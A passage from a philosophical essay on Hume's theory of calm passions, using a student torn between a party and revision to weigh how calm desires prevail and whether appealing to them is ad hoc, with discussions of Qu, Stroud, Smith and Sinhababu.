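But none of these phrases means that people feel nothing. If we know something more by its effects than by its feeling, we still know it a little by its feeling, and "in a manner" weakens "imperceptible". Qu adds that calm passions produce "little emotion", not none, and that if they had no sensation, people could hardly confuse them with reason because of a similar sensation. Hume says that reason, too, works without any "sensible emotion", yet he thinks we feel our beliefs, since their liveliness is what makes them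 beliefs. So by "emotion" he probably means agitation, in the sense that Garrett describes.

Hume's general view of the mind counts even more strongly against unfelt passions. He says that the sensations of pride and humility are "their very being and essence", so if the pleasure goes, no pride is left. In Book 1 he also contrasts passions with outside objects. When he returns to his room after an hour and finds the fire lower, he supposes it kept burning while he was out, because otherwise he could not make sense of what he sees. But he says we never need to suppose that passions "existed and operated, when they were not perceiv'd".

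If nobody feels calm passions, Hume explains the difference between the passions the student reports and the way she behaves by a passion she did not perceive, which he says we never need to do. So he had good reason to think that people feel calm passions, however faintly, and he mostly writes that they do. Shaw's dispositions may be a better theory of motivation, but they fit poorly with Hume's view that passions are perceptions.

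If the student does feel her calm desire, she should be able to find it by looking harder. Baillie suggests that a practised observer could pick out a calm passion among more violent ones, and Qu compares this with a story that Hume borrowed from *Don Quixote* for his essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The others laugh at them until they empty the cask and find an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom.

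The other drinkers missed the leather and the iron. Qu also imagines a drinker who notices the cherry in a Barolo but takes it for strawberry. The student might be making either mistake. If she is like Sancho's friends, her wish to go to the party keeps her from noticing a faint desire to pass, and she may notice it on a quieter evening. If she is like the Barolo drinker, she has already noticed the desire but mistakes it for a judgment that she ought to revise. A quieter evening will not help with that, because she has to learn what a faint desire is like.

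John Immerwahr finds a similar idea in Hume's essay *Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion*, which recommends a delicate taste and warns against delicate passions. Immerwahr takes "taste" to correspond to the calm passions and "passion" to the violent ones, so on this reading Hume advises people to become more sensitive to their calm passions. Qu thinks such people would presumably also be better at telling their calm passions from their reasoning.

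Not everyone who looks inward finds what Hume describes. Qu says that some students in this position would report a faint desire to stay in and study, while others would say it was more like a belief. Hume would say that the second group fails to notice a desire that is there. But he has no independent evidence for this, unlike Sancho's kinsmen in "Of the Standard of Taste", who were laughed at for tasting leather and iron in a wine until a key on a leather thong was found in the barrel.

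## How calm passions prevail over violent ones

Suppose the student has a faint desire to pass her test and has mistaken it for reason. Hume still has to explain how that desire kept her from a party she badly wanted to go to. A calm passion need not be weak, so her desire could have prevailed, but this doesn't explain how it did. Hume explains how calm passions prevail in the later sections of *Of the will and direct passions*, the third part of Book 2 (T 2.3.4–8). Inoue (2013), in *The causes of the calm and the violent passions in Hume's Treatise*, complains that commentators have almost ignored these sections.

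### What stirs a passion up

Hume mostly explains what makes a passion violent, and a passion tends to be calm when those causes are missing. His main principle is that when two emotions occur together, the stronger absorbs the weaker and takes over its agitation. For example, when a man is deeply in love, quarrels with his mistress strengthen his love, although anger is closer to hatred. Hume also says that politicians who want a piece of news to affect someone first make him curious and then keep him waiting, because his impatience will strengthen whatever passion the news arouses.

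Opposition has the same effect. When a desire meets a contrary desire or an obstacle in the world, the clash disturbs the animal spirits, and the stronger desire absorbs the disturbance. Hume thinks this is why people want what they are forbidden to have. He concludes that duty is seldom able to overcome a passion and tends to inflame it when it fails. In the *Dissertation on the Passions* he softened "seldom able" to "not always able".

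Uncertainty agitates people because they keep jumping from one view of a thing to another. Hiding part of an object excites them too, because the imagination works to fill in the rest. Hume says that security and despair, though opposites, both calm a passion because they end uncertainty.

The student's wish to go out has most of these advantages. She doesn't know who will be at the party, her friends keep sending her messages, and she has told herself she mustn't go. Her desire to pass the test has none of them, because the date is fixed and nobody is stopping her from revising.

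Annette Baier, whom Inoue discusses, saw a difficulty here. If opposition agitates whichever passion prevails, a calm passion that defeats a violent one should itself become violent. Baier suggests that by "calm passion" Hume usually means one that is typically calm, though it may flare up when opposed. This reading preserves the claim that calm passions can prevail, but it weakens Hume's explanation of why people mistake them for reason. If the student's desire to pass flared up whenever she thought of the party, she would notice it. Some people do feel such a surge when they resist temptation, but to explain the mistake in everyone else, Hume needs calm passions that prevail without much struggle.

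### Custom

Hume says that nothing increases and diminishes our passions more than custom. When people do something for the first time, their spirits move with difficulty, which agitates them. Novelty therefore makes both pleasant and painful things affect us more. With repetition, the agitation dies down and the action becomes easy. Hume calls this ease "facility" and says that an inclination to perform the action follows it. Moderate ease is itself a pleasure, and it can bring people to like what they at first found harsh. Too much of it makes an action so effortless that it bores them.

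Custom therefore affects feeling and action differently. Hume borrows a remark from "a late eminent philosopher", whom scholars identify as Joseph Butler, that custom strengthens active habits and weakens passive ones. A nurse in her first week on a ward may be so upset by a patient's pain that she is slow to help. After ten years she feels much less upset and reaches the bedside sooner, because repetition has made her concern both calmer and stronger.

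Habit is probably Hume's best explanation of how a calm desire can prevail over a violent one. If the student has revised every weekday evening for three years, sitting down to work after supper takes her little effort, and the habit strengthens her desire to pass. The party is exciting partly because it is new, but she has no habit of going to parties on a Tuesday to strengthen her desire to go. Her habit of revising also explains why she hardly feels the desire to pass, which has become a settled passion.

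The explanation does not cover a student who has never revised before and does so tonight for the first time.

### Distance and general ideas

Hume says that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. He traces this to the imagination, because our passions grow more violent as our ideas of good and evil grow more vivid. We are always aware of ourselves and of where we are now. To think of something distant, we must pass in thought over everything in between, and our attention keeps returning to the present, so the idea stays faint. Hume observes that a man will ignore talk of his condition in thirty years but attend to what will happen tomorrow, and that a mirror breaking at home troubles us more than a house burning down hundreds of leagues away.

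Distance in time weakens our ideas more than distance in space does. A merchant who trades with the West Indies cares about what happens in Jamaica, but few people look far enough ahead to dread remote accidents. Hume's reason is that the parts of space exist together, so we can see several at once and pass easily between them in thought. No two parts of time exist together, so the mind has to go through them one by one.

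General ideas are also faint because we can only think of pleasure in general by picturing a particular pleasure, and since many others would serve as well, the picture keeps changing. A pleasure we know therefore attracts us more than one we admit is greater but know nothing about. Hume uses this principle to explain why the Athenians so easily gave up the unknown advantage that Themistocles offered them. He also applies it to philosophers, who he thinks never waver between profit and honesty because they only decide the question in general. An orator can reverse the effect by describing a thing in detail.

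But distance and generality calm a passion by weakening the idea behind it, and Hume says that near objects influence the will much more than distant ones. The student's degree is two years off and she thinks of it only as "doing well", while the party is tonight and she can picture the people in the kitchen. Hume's principles seem to imply that, without a habit to help her, she will go. He agrees that people often give in, but he also describes a time when the distant good has the advantage.

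### Choosing a year ahead

In "Of the Origin of Government" (Book 3, T 3.2.7), Hume says that when he considers an action he is to perform a year from now, he always resolves to prefer the greater good, whether or not it will then be the nearer one. At that distance, the difference between having something at once and having it a little later disappears, and only the general qualities of good and evil affect him. This, he says, gives rise to what "in an improper sense we call reason". As the time approaches, he begins to notice the circumstances he had overlooked. He then feels a new inclination to the present good and finds it hard to keep his resolution.

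Distance weakens the desire for the greater good, but it also weakens the rival desire. A calm passion can therefore win easily if the choice comes early enough.

Psychologists and economists now describe such changes of mind with a formula, and neuroscientists have looked for their causes in the brain. The example that follows is modern and not Hume's, since he never put numbers on the passions. Suppose a woman can have £10 after 10 days or £15 after 12 days, but not both, and that the value she places on each reward is

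value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Today the £10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the £15 is worth 15/13, or 1.15, so she prefers the £15. On day 10 she can have the £10 at once, so it is worth 10/1, or 10. The £15 is still two days away and is worth 15/3, or 5, so she now prefers the £10.

| Day | Value of £10 on day 10 | Value of £15 on day 12 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | £15 |
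| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | neither |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | £10 |

She has learned nothing new about either reward, since she knew both amounts and both dates from the start. She still wants the £15, and values it more than four times as highly on day 10 as on day 0, but the value of the £10 has risen elevenfold over the same ten days.

The reversal comes from the shape of the formula. If each day of delay instead took a tenth off a reward's remaining value, the £15 would be worth about 1.2 times as much as the £10 on every day up to day ten, and she would never change her mind.

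The formula also fits Hume's remark about choosing a year ahead. A year before the £10 is due, the £15 is worth 1.49 times as much as the £10, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two sums, so the two-day gap hardly counts. But the formula only covers the influence of each reward on her choice, which in Hume's terms is the strength of her desires. Hume also thinks she will feel more agitation as the £10 comes near.

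A rationalist may say that she chose the £15 by reason on the first day and that passion overpowered her reason on the tenth. Hume can reply that her judgment is the same on both days. She still believes that £15 is more than £10 and that two days is a short wait, so this judgment alone cannot have determined her preference. The rationalist can answer that the judgment still moves her on the tenth day but is no longer enough. So the example does not refute the rationalist, though Hume can explain both choices by the changing strength of two desires.

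Hume says he may regret this weakness and try to cure it by study, reflection, the advice of friends, frequent meditation and repeated resolution. When these fail, he will gladly accept an outside restraint. The woman could do the same on day 0 by signing away her right to the £10.

Hume thinks that governments began as a restraint of this kind. People cannot stop preferring the near to the remote, but they can give a few magistrates an immediate interest in enforcing justice. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail at once if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people need a government to see that the work gets done, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

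### Strength of mind

Hume calls the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones "strength of mind". In the second *Enquiry* he lists it among the qualities useful to the person who has them. He says that all men want happiness equally but few find it, in considerable part because they cannot resist present ease or pleasure for the sake of something more distant.

Hume thinks that nobody has such constant strength of mind that they never give in to a violent passion. He says that metaphysicians have commonly supposed, wrongly, that only one kind of motive directs the will. Some thought it was always the prospect of the greatest possible good, but men often knowingly act against their own interest. Others, such as John Locke, thought it was present uneasiness, but men often resist a violent passion to carry out their plans. Both kinds of motive affect the will, and which one prevails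 depends on the person's general character and current mood. Even a man of very steady character has bad days and cannot always keep away from what tempts him. Hume concludes that it is very hard to predict what people will do when their motives conflict.

Qu writes that strength of mind determines whether a person's calm or violent passions have more causal power. If strength of mind is just the prevalence of calm passions, it cannot explain why they prevailed in the student, just as a team's habit of winning cannot explain its victories. It explains something only if it is a lasting trait with causes of its own, such as custom.

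Hume's definition of strength of mind also covers people he may not have meant to include. A man who has drunk at the same pub every night for twenty years may desire his evening there calmly and strongly. One night his daughter's tears fill him with violent remorse, and he goes anyway. His calm passion has prevailed over a violent one, so he meets the definition. Hume's description in the second *Enquiry* excludes him, because the strong-minded man there keeps in view the distant pursuits that secure his happiness and honour.

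### Can people acquire it?

McIntyre (2006), in *Strength of mind*, remarks that Hume says surprisingly little about how people achieve this trait. She argues that his theory of the passions can still provide a defensible account of it, and compares the result with autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself.

Some commentators have concluded that for Hume only indirect, social methods work, such as state punishment or other people's approval and disapproval. They can cite his list of failed remedies and his statement that men cannot change their natures. But a threat of punishment often works by arousing fear, which may be as violent as the passion it restrains. A man who doesn't steal his neighbour's sheep only because he is terrified of hanging lacks strength of mind in Hume's sense, though he may acquire a calm regard for property if he obeys for long enough.

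Others find in Hume a method based on habit, in which people learn to notice regularities in their own minds and use what they notice to change them. The student might find, for instance, that she gives in whenever she revises in the kitchen, and so move upstairs.

Elizabeth Radcliffe recommends something similar in an interview published by her university, William & Mary. People tend to compare themselves with others and feel envy. She suggests that they try attending to other people's good features, or thinking about their own accomplishments until they feel a proper pride in them. She adds that Hume emphasizes habits of mind, and that doing this is much harder for someone who has not made it habitual.

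I think what Hume says about custom better supports the second reading, which is also compatible with his pessimism in Book 3. The remedies he calls ineffectual there are kinds of thinking, advising and resolving, not the repeated action that produces an active habit. But the student cannot form a habit of revising until she has resisted temptation a few times without one. She may need outside help at first, perhaps from her mother, who could keep her phone every evening for a month. After that, she may be able to manage on her own.

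### Do reflection and resolution bring reason back?

At T 2.3.8.13, Hume says that violent passions generally have a more powerful influence on the will, but that calm ones, "when corroborated by reflection, and seconded by resolution", can often control them at their most furious. The next year, in Book 3, he listed reflection and resolution among the remedies that fail. The two passages are consistent if reflection and resolution help often but not reliably. A more serious problem for Hume is that reflection sounds like reasoning, which would mean that reason helps to defeat a passion.

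Radcliffe (2019), in *Ruly and Unruly Passions*, finds that few if any major writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries thought that reason could produce an action without a passion. Even Clarke and Ralph Cudworth, another English rationalist, accepted that action requires passion. But many writers of the period held that reason must govern the passions, and Hume denied that it could. If reflection decides which passion prevails, Hume seems to have conceded the point they cared about most.

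Hume can answer that reflection only changes the ideas on which the passions depend. If the student thinks about what failing would involve, such as repeating the year and explaining it to her father, her desire to pass will become stronger, though probably less calm. Or she may think of tonight's party as one of about forty she will be invited to before she graduates, and want to go less. Someone who did not care about passing could think about the same consequences and still go out.

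Deliberate reflection is also an action, so on Hume's view people need a motive for it. Even if the student's desire to pass was too weak to keep her at home, it may be strong enough to make her stop and think, because a minute's thought is a much smaller sacrifice than missing the party. The reflection may then strengthen the desire.

Hutcheson, who also denied that reason alone moves anyone, had made a very similar claim. In a passage Inoue compares with Hume's, Hutcheson says that we gain command over particular passions mainly by strengthening the general desire through frequent reflection and making it habitual. So Hume could give reflection a role in self-command without treating it as a motive.

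Resolution is harder to account for. The second *Enquiry* attributes our general resolutions to calm passions, so Hume can explain why the student resolved on Sunday to stay in on Tuesday. He also has to explain why that resolution affects her on Tuesday, when the party is near and she wants to go. A rationalist will say that she recognizes her earlier decision as a reason to stay in. Hume could say that she dislikes the thought of being someone who gives in, much as his just man cares about his character in his own eyes, or that she has a habit of doing what she has resolved to do. He does not say which, but it cannot be the habit if this is the first resolution she has ever tried to keep.

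## Is the appeal to calm passions ad hoc?

Barry Stroud wrote in *Hume* (1977) that Hume "does not prove, or even make very plausible" the claim that a passion must be present whenever someone acts. Rachel Cohon, in *Hume's Morality* (2008), found the appeal to calm passions inadequate as a claim based on experience. Both think Hume has too little evidence. The student noticed no desire to revise and would have stayed in just the same if reason had kept her there, so only Hume's theory gives grounds to think that a calm passion did. Qu discusses this as the charge that the appeal is ad hoc, meaning that Hume makes it only to save the thesis.

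Daniel Shaw describes a similar case in *Hume's Theory of Motivation* (1989). A parent planning the family budget sets money aside for the children's education, and remembers only some reasoning about how much to save each month to get them all through university. Hume would say that a calm kindness to children motivated the parent. In the second part, Shaw concedes that this is a "lame argument" if calm passions are very faint feelings. As Stroud had pointed out, there is no independent evidence that such feelings are always present.

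Scientists sometimes save a theory by supposing something nobody has seen, and they are sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they expected it. Mercury strayed too, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, supposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both suppositions were reasonable at the time, and observation showed which was right. Hume's critics think he has no comparable observation to support his appeal to calm passions.

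### What the reply does to the odds

Some invented numbers make the charge easier to weigh. Take rationalism here to be the view that reason sometimes moves people by itself. Suppose a reader has studied Hume's other arguments and thinks his thesis three times as likely as rationalism, so the odds are 3:1. The reader then hears the student say that she felt no desire to revise and that reason kept her in. A rationalist would expect such reports, so give this one a probability of 0.9 if rationalism is true. If every motive includes a passion, and people generally notice their passions, the report is surprising, so give it 0.1 on Hume's thesis. Bayes' theorem tells the reader to multiply each side of the odds by the probability it gives to the report:

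3 × 0.1 : 1 × 0.9 = 0.3 : 0.9 = 1 : 3

The reader should now think rationalism three times as likely as Hume's thesis.

Hume replies that the report is not surprising, because people easily mistake calm passions for reason. If the reader is certain that Hume is right about this, the report has a probability of 0.9 under his thesis too, and the odds stay at 3:1. If the reader gives this explanation only an even chance of being true, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the odds fall to 1.5:0.9, or about 1.7:1.

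| Chance that the calm-passion story is true | Probability of the report on Hume's thesis | Probability of the report on rationalism | New odds, Hume's thesis to rationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1:3 |
| even | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 1.7:1 |
| certain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3:1 |

So the reply can answer the objection, but it cannot support Hume's thesis. At best it makes the thesis predict the report as well as rationalism does, so the report is no evidence for either. A reader who started out thinking rationalism more likely would have no reason to change their mind.

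How much Hume's thesis recovers depends on how probable the calm-passion story is apart from the cases he uses it to explain. Calling the story ad hoc amounts to saying that this probability is low. If it is one in ten, the report has a probability of 0.18 given Hume's thesis, and the odds are 3:5, slightly against the thesis.

Hume's appeal to calm passions has some support. Cases like that of the wine importer, whose calm aversion to ruin turns violent when ruin is close, make it likely that calm desires exist and that people overlook them. But Hume's thesis also requires that such a desire be present every time somebody seems to act from reason, and these cases do not show that.

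More reports like the student's would lower the odds of Hume's thesis only slightly. If the reader gives the calm-passion story an even chance, a second such report brings the odds down from about 1.7:1 to about 1.5:1, and later ones hardly change them. The story, if true, explains all the reports, but if it is false, a couple of reports are enough to nearly refute the thesis. After two reports, the reader has therefore nearly ruled out that the thesis is true and the story false, which made up half of the thesis's original probability.

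### Defining desire by what it does

Stroud thought Hume could avoid the demand for evidence by changing what "desire" means. He suggested that wanting something may just be a state in which, when you come to believe an action will lead to it, you are moved to take that action. The student believes that revising will help her pass, and she revises, so she wants to pass. Nobody has to find a feeling in her to say so, just as nobody has to find anything in a sugar lump besides its tendency to dissolve in water to call it soluble. Stroud presents this dispositional account of desire as a departure from Hume, who thought that passions were feelings.

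Michael Smith gave the idea its best-known form in *The Moral Problem*, which relies on a difference in "direction of fit". A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire moves us to change the world to fit it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, trace this difference to Elizabeth Anscombe's story about a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the man has made the mistake. If the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the detective's record.

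Smith explains the metaphor by saying that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. Suppose a woman who believes that her front door is shut sees it standing open. She stops believing that it is shut, but if she wants it shut, she still wants that and gets up to close it.

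Smith argues that having a reason that moves you means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Only desires are states of this kind, so every such reason includes a desire. He offers this as a theory in Hume's spirit, and according to Qu he means it to describe how we explain actions by their aims, not what causes them. John Bricke, in *Mind and Morality* (1996), uses the same idea to interpret Hume, but as a causal claim. Suppose someone says that the student's belief that she ought to revise made her sit down. Bricke would reply that if it did, it was not really a belief, because anything that moves someone to act has the direction of fit of a desire. He admits that the resulting theory is only "insecurely Hume's".

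Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's test misclassifies many mental states. A driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Fred watches black clouds approach and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't. By Smith's test, his conviction looks more like a wish. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers football team only while it is winning. Her desire that the team win disappears when she sees it losing, as a belief would under the test.

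Smith could avoid the driver's case by saying that a belief disappears when the person comes to *believe* the contrary. But then he would be using belief to explain what belief is. Sobel and Copp see no way to avoid both problems, since a mere appearance is too weak to remove a belief and anything stronger already involves one.

Their objections do not show that beliefs and desires are the same kind of thing, but Bricke needs a test precise enough to justify overruling a person who says a judgment moved her, and Smith's is not. Philip Pettit had already replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments did not settle the central issue in Hume's favour. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) goes further by disputing the assumption behind such arguments that desires can motivate because they have some special feature, such as direction of fit,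 that beliefs must lack.

### Qu's dilemma

Qu argues that even a perfect definition would not help Hume, because it would save the thesis either by making it trivial or by breaking one of Hume's own rules. If "egg-breaker" means whatever breaks eggs, then it is certain that only egg-breakers break eggs, but we learn nothing about how eggs break. In the same way, if "desire" means whatever gives a person a goal and moves her towards it, then a desire is bound to be present whenever she acts. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Smith's argument give the same warning about defining desire so broadly.

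Rationalists could accept this definition without changing their view, by saying that reason sets some of our goals and is therefore, in this new sense, a passion. But Hume plainly meant to refute them, and he mocked explanations of this sort. He ridiculed the ancient philosophers for saying that anything that puzzled them arose from "a faculty or an occult quality" and then considering the question settled.

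Suppose instead that an egg-breaker is a metal tool, and that we declare it a conceptual truth that only egg-breakers break eggs. The claim is now informative, but we have ruled out, without checking, that dropping an egg on the floor could break it. Hume rejects this kind of reasoning about causes because he holds that a priori "any thing may produce any thing". For him, a passion is a felt state of mind with a character of its own, so only experience can show that nothing else ever sets a person's goals.

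Qu accepts defining things by what they do, provided that they also have other properties we can check. Physicists describe the Higgs boson as the particle that gives elementary particles their mass, but also as a vibration of the Higgs field. If tiny fairies turned out to give particles their mass, physicists would not conclude that Higgs bosons were fairies. Likewise, a desire defined by what it does must also match an independent description, and we have to find out whether the state that moves the student fits that description. Both sides agree about what that state does, so Qu thinks we must ask how it feels. He says it feels like a belief, which brings back the original charge.

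Dispositional explanations are sometimes more informative than Qu suggests. If a glass broke because it was fragile, it was not a tough glass hit with a sledgehammer. If the student stayed in because she wanted to pass, she did not stay in because her parents had locked the door, and we can expect her at a revision class on Saturday. But this explanation leaves open whether reason made her want to pass.

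According to Shaw's summary, Thomas Nagel thinks that reason alone sometimes moves people, for instance when they provide for their own future. Nagel accepts that they have a desire in such cases, because he thinks this may be only another way of saying that something motivated them. Stroud accepts Hume's claim that reason alone never produces action, and Nagel rejects it, yet both can talk about desire in nearly the same way. So this definition of desire cannot settle the dispute between Hume and the rationalists.

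### Qu's defence from simplicity

Qu thinks Hume should keep his thesis as a claim about what experience shows, and can answer the charge without redefining anything. Hume describes his method as drawing general principles from many particular cases. A principle that fits the cases well enough can survive some apparent counterexamples, just as people do not give up arithmetic when a column of figures comes out wrong. Hume also argued for his thesis before he mentioned calm passions, so he was not inventing a theory and its defence together.

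Several principles may fit most of the same cases, so we need a way to choose between them. Qu finds three standards in Hume's writings: a good theory agrees with experience, explains a great deal, and is simple. Hume complained, for example, that ancient astronomers' systems of the heavens were so intricate that something simpler had to replace them. He thought inventing a new principle for every new phenomenon was a sure sign of error.

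Qu then compares two hypotheses about what sets a person's ends, as opposed to showing her the means:

- **Hume's hypothesis.** Whatever sets an end is a passion.
- **The rationalist hypothesis.** Whatever sets an end is either a passion or reason.

Hume's account is simpler to state. Qu thinks it also assumes fewer kinds of thing, because rationalists accept that passions often set ends and then add a special faculty of practical reason. On explanatory power, he admits that each side can claim to fit its own general psychology. Hume can attribute the calming of passions to custom, which he also uses to explain our beliefs about causes, and rationalists can give a connected account too. But Qu thinks rationalists leave more unexplained, because practical reason is itself mysterious.

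He concedes that Hume does worse on agreement with experience. Although some people in the student's position notice a faint desire, he grants for the sake of argument that the felt evidence favours the rationalist. He claims that Hume's preference for his own thesis is still reasonable, even for someone who cares much more about agreement with experience than about the other two standards. He does not claim that Hume wins by two standards to one, since there is no fixed way of weighing them.

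The hypothesis that reason sets every end is as simple as Hume's. Qu replies that it fits the evidence too poorly, because in many clear cases, such as when a man lashes out in anger, reason sets no end. The cases that are difficult for Hume are fewer and more doubtful.

Qu's other argument uses one of Hume's rules for judging causes and effects (T 1.3.15.6), which holds that the same effect always has the same cause. Qu takes the rule to concern the deepest causes, so it allows that either a match or lightning can start a fire, because in both cases heat acts on something that can burn. Hume's thesis fits the rule, since it gives a single cause for all motivation. Rationalists say that passion sets the end on some occasions and reason on others, so to satisfy the rule they would have to find something deeper that passion and reason share. Qu thinks they would not want to find it, because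 reason would then lose its special status.

Once Hume has his theory, he can go back to the student and conclude that a calm passion moved her. Qu compares this with Hume's treatment of the "monkish virtues", such as fasting and self-denial. Hume first argued that virtues are qualities useful or agreeable to their owner or to others. Although many people admired the monkish virtues, he then moved them to the list of vices because he thought they did nobody any good.

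Someone committed to Hume's thesis is right to infer an unnoticed passion from the student's report. If they start by giving the calm-passion story an even chance, the report raises the probability that the story is true, assuming the thesis is, from 0.5 to 0.9 (0.45 out of 0.5). But the report also lowers the odds of the thesis itself from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. Qu's arguments from simplicity are reasons for starting with high odds on the thesis, and Hume needs them to be good reasons.

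### What a rationalist can answer

Hume's hypothesis that every end comes from a passion implies Qu's rationalist hypothesis that every end comes from a passion or from reason. A statement cannot be less probable than another that implies it, so the hypothesis as Qu words it must be at least as likely as Hume's. To make it a real rival, rationalists must add that reason does set some ends. Their claim is then less simple than Hume's, but in the way that "some swans are white and some are black" is less simple than "all swans are white". It is reasonable to prefer the simpler statement until someone reports a black swan, and the student is at least a reported counterexample to Hume's claim.

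It is also unclear whether rationalists need more kinds of thing than Hume does. Hume already believes in reason, so rationalists could say they only credit it with one more power. They may need fewer mental states in the student's case. Everyone can agree that she judged that she ought to revise, but Hume adds a passion that she did not notice. Qu distinguishes having fewer kinds of thing from having fewer things, and Hume's thesis seems to do better only on kinds.

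Rationalists can answer the charge of mystery by noting that Hume treats a parent's kindness to children as an instinct and leaves it unexplained. They can ask why they may not do the same with practical reason. Hume does have an advantage, because everyone agrees that parents are kind to their children, whereas the existence of practical reason is what the two sides dispute.

The rule about causes applies here only if acting from passion and acting from reason are the same effect. Qu says there is no principled way to separate them, because people behave in much the same way in both cases. But a student who revises because she thinks she ought to and one who revises because she is terrified of failing may behave alike and feel very different, and such feelings matter in Hume's method. Hume may also have trouble following the rule, since he derives some passions from pleasure and pain and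 others from instinct. He would have to show that all these passions have a common source, which is roughly what Qu demands of the rationalists.

Perhaps the rationalists' best reply draws on Hume's rejection of the theory that self-love lies behind everything we do. On this theory, a man who helps a stranger is secretly pleasing himself. The theory is simpler than Hume's own view, which allows both self-love and benevolence, and its defenders can answer every apparent counterexample by saying that people may not recognize their own selfishness. In an appendix to the second *Enquiry*, Hume blames the theory on a "love of simplicity" that has led philosophers into much false reasoning, and he trusts the ordinary appearance of kindness. Rationalists can ask him to also trust the ordinary appearance of being moved by reason.

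Qu takes the passage to show that Hume weighs simplicity against other things. He thinks that the theory of self-love has many clear counterexamples and that Hume's thesis has only a few doubtful ones. This is a fair distinction if cases like the student's are few. But people who get up early for dull jobs, or return money nobody would have missed, describe themselves much as she does.

We also need good arguments for Hume's thesis to give it high starting odds, and he later dropped most of his. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) says that philosophers often defend Humean theories as simple but have rarely spelled out the argument, and concludes that the argument has several problems. Simplicity seems to justify taking Hume's thesis seriously, and perhaps preferring it when the evidence is even, but it is a weak reason to tell the student that she is wrong about herself.

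### Sinhababu's independent marks of desire

Neil Sinhababu tries to supply the evidence that Stroud found missing. Like Qu, he treats the claim that desire lies behind all our actions as an empirical one about human beings, and he allows that other creatures might work differently. He defended this claim at length in *Humean Nature* (2017). His method, which he summarizes in *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), is to identify desire by several of its effects and then look for those effects in cases where people seem to act without desire.

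A desire moves people to do what they think will satisfy it. It also causes pleasure when they learn that they are more likely to get what they want, or picture it vividly, and displeasure when they learn that they are less likely to get it. It draws their attention to what they want, so that a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the pie and not the grain of the table. Vivid images strengthen all these effects. Desires also come in two kinds, which feel different. Someone who looks forward to a good meal feels delight or disappointment, while someone who is afraid of missing a flight feels anxiety or relief. Sinhababu calls the second kind aversions.

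This makes the thesis more than a matter of definition. If people regularly acted for ends that never pleased, worried or distracted them, Sinhababu would have to give it up. His doctoral dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), treated motivation and pleasure as necessary effects of desire and the effects on attention as contingent. Qu's rule about causes might seem to forbid necessary effects, but Sinhababu can say that a state that never caused pleasure or displeasure would not count as a desire, and we would still have to find out whether the states that move people do cause these feelings.

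In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) applies the account to a teacher much like the student. The teacher has promised to return his pupils' papers tomorrow, and friends come by on their way to a party. In the version Sinhababu calls the Tempted Grader, the teacher weighs the two options. The party seems exciting and grading dreary, but he dreads facing his pupils without their papers. Sinhababu explains this by the teacher's desire for the party and his aversion to breaking his promise.

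An opponent could explain the teacher's case just as briefly, by a desire for the party and a belief that he ought to keep his promise. Sinhababu answers with the example of a man who is surrounded by bees and moves away. The man feels anxious rather than disappointed, and no moral belief is involved, so everybody has to accept that aversions move people. If an aversion can also explain why the teacher stays in, a special motive of duty is unnecessary.

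In the other version, the Unwavering Grader never seriously considers going. He is a little sorry to miss the party and feels even less about the grading. This is closer to Hume's calm passion, and Sinhababu explains it in a way that Hume would recognize. Moral wrongness is an abstract idea that calls up few images, and a man who always keeps his promises doesn't picture himself breaking one, so his aversion to breaking them stays calm.

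Sinhababu compares this with being offered $100 for his family if he jumps from a fourth-floor window. His desire to stay alive would make him refuse, but he would feel little because he wouldn't imagine the fall. If a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders for the same jump, Sinhababu would have to think about it, and imagining hitting the ground would make the same desire violent. The example helps Hume because nobody doubts that the desire to live was also present in the first case.

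On Sinhababu's account, the student's friends can look for signs that she wants to pass. Suppose she opens a chapter she thought she understood and finds that she doesn't. Her chance of passing has dropped, and the party is no nearer. If she suddenly feels anxious, she probably wants to pass, or at least not to fail. Looking up at once when a stranger on a bus mentions the examination is another sign. Neither test requires her to notice a faint feeling while she is quietly reading.

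Evidence of this kind can favor the desire explanation, which the calm-passion reply alone cannot do. Suppose the sinking feeling has a probability of 0.9 if a desire to pass is keeping the student in, and 0.6 if judgment alone is. A reader who put the odds in favor of desire at about 1.7:1 after her first report should now raise them to 2.5:1. A rationalist will dispute the 0.6. Rationalists can agree that she wants to pass but say that her desire was too weak that evening to keep her in without her judgment. If they expect the sinking feeling as confidently as Sinhababu does, the odds do not change.

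Sinhababu has two answers. First, people tend to be pleased by the prospect of the same things they are moved to bring about, and upset by the prospect of losing them, and a theory on which belief alone can motivate does not explain why. Second, he says that if his opponents add that some beliefs also cause pleasure, direct attention and respond to vivid images, they have given those beliefs all the properties of desire, and his theory is simpler. This appeal to simplicity is more persuasive than Qu's, because Sinhababu claims that his theory matches the evidence before he compares the theories.

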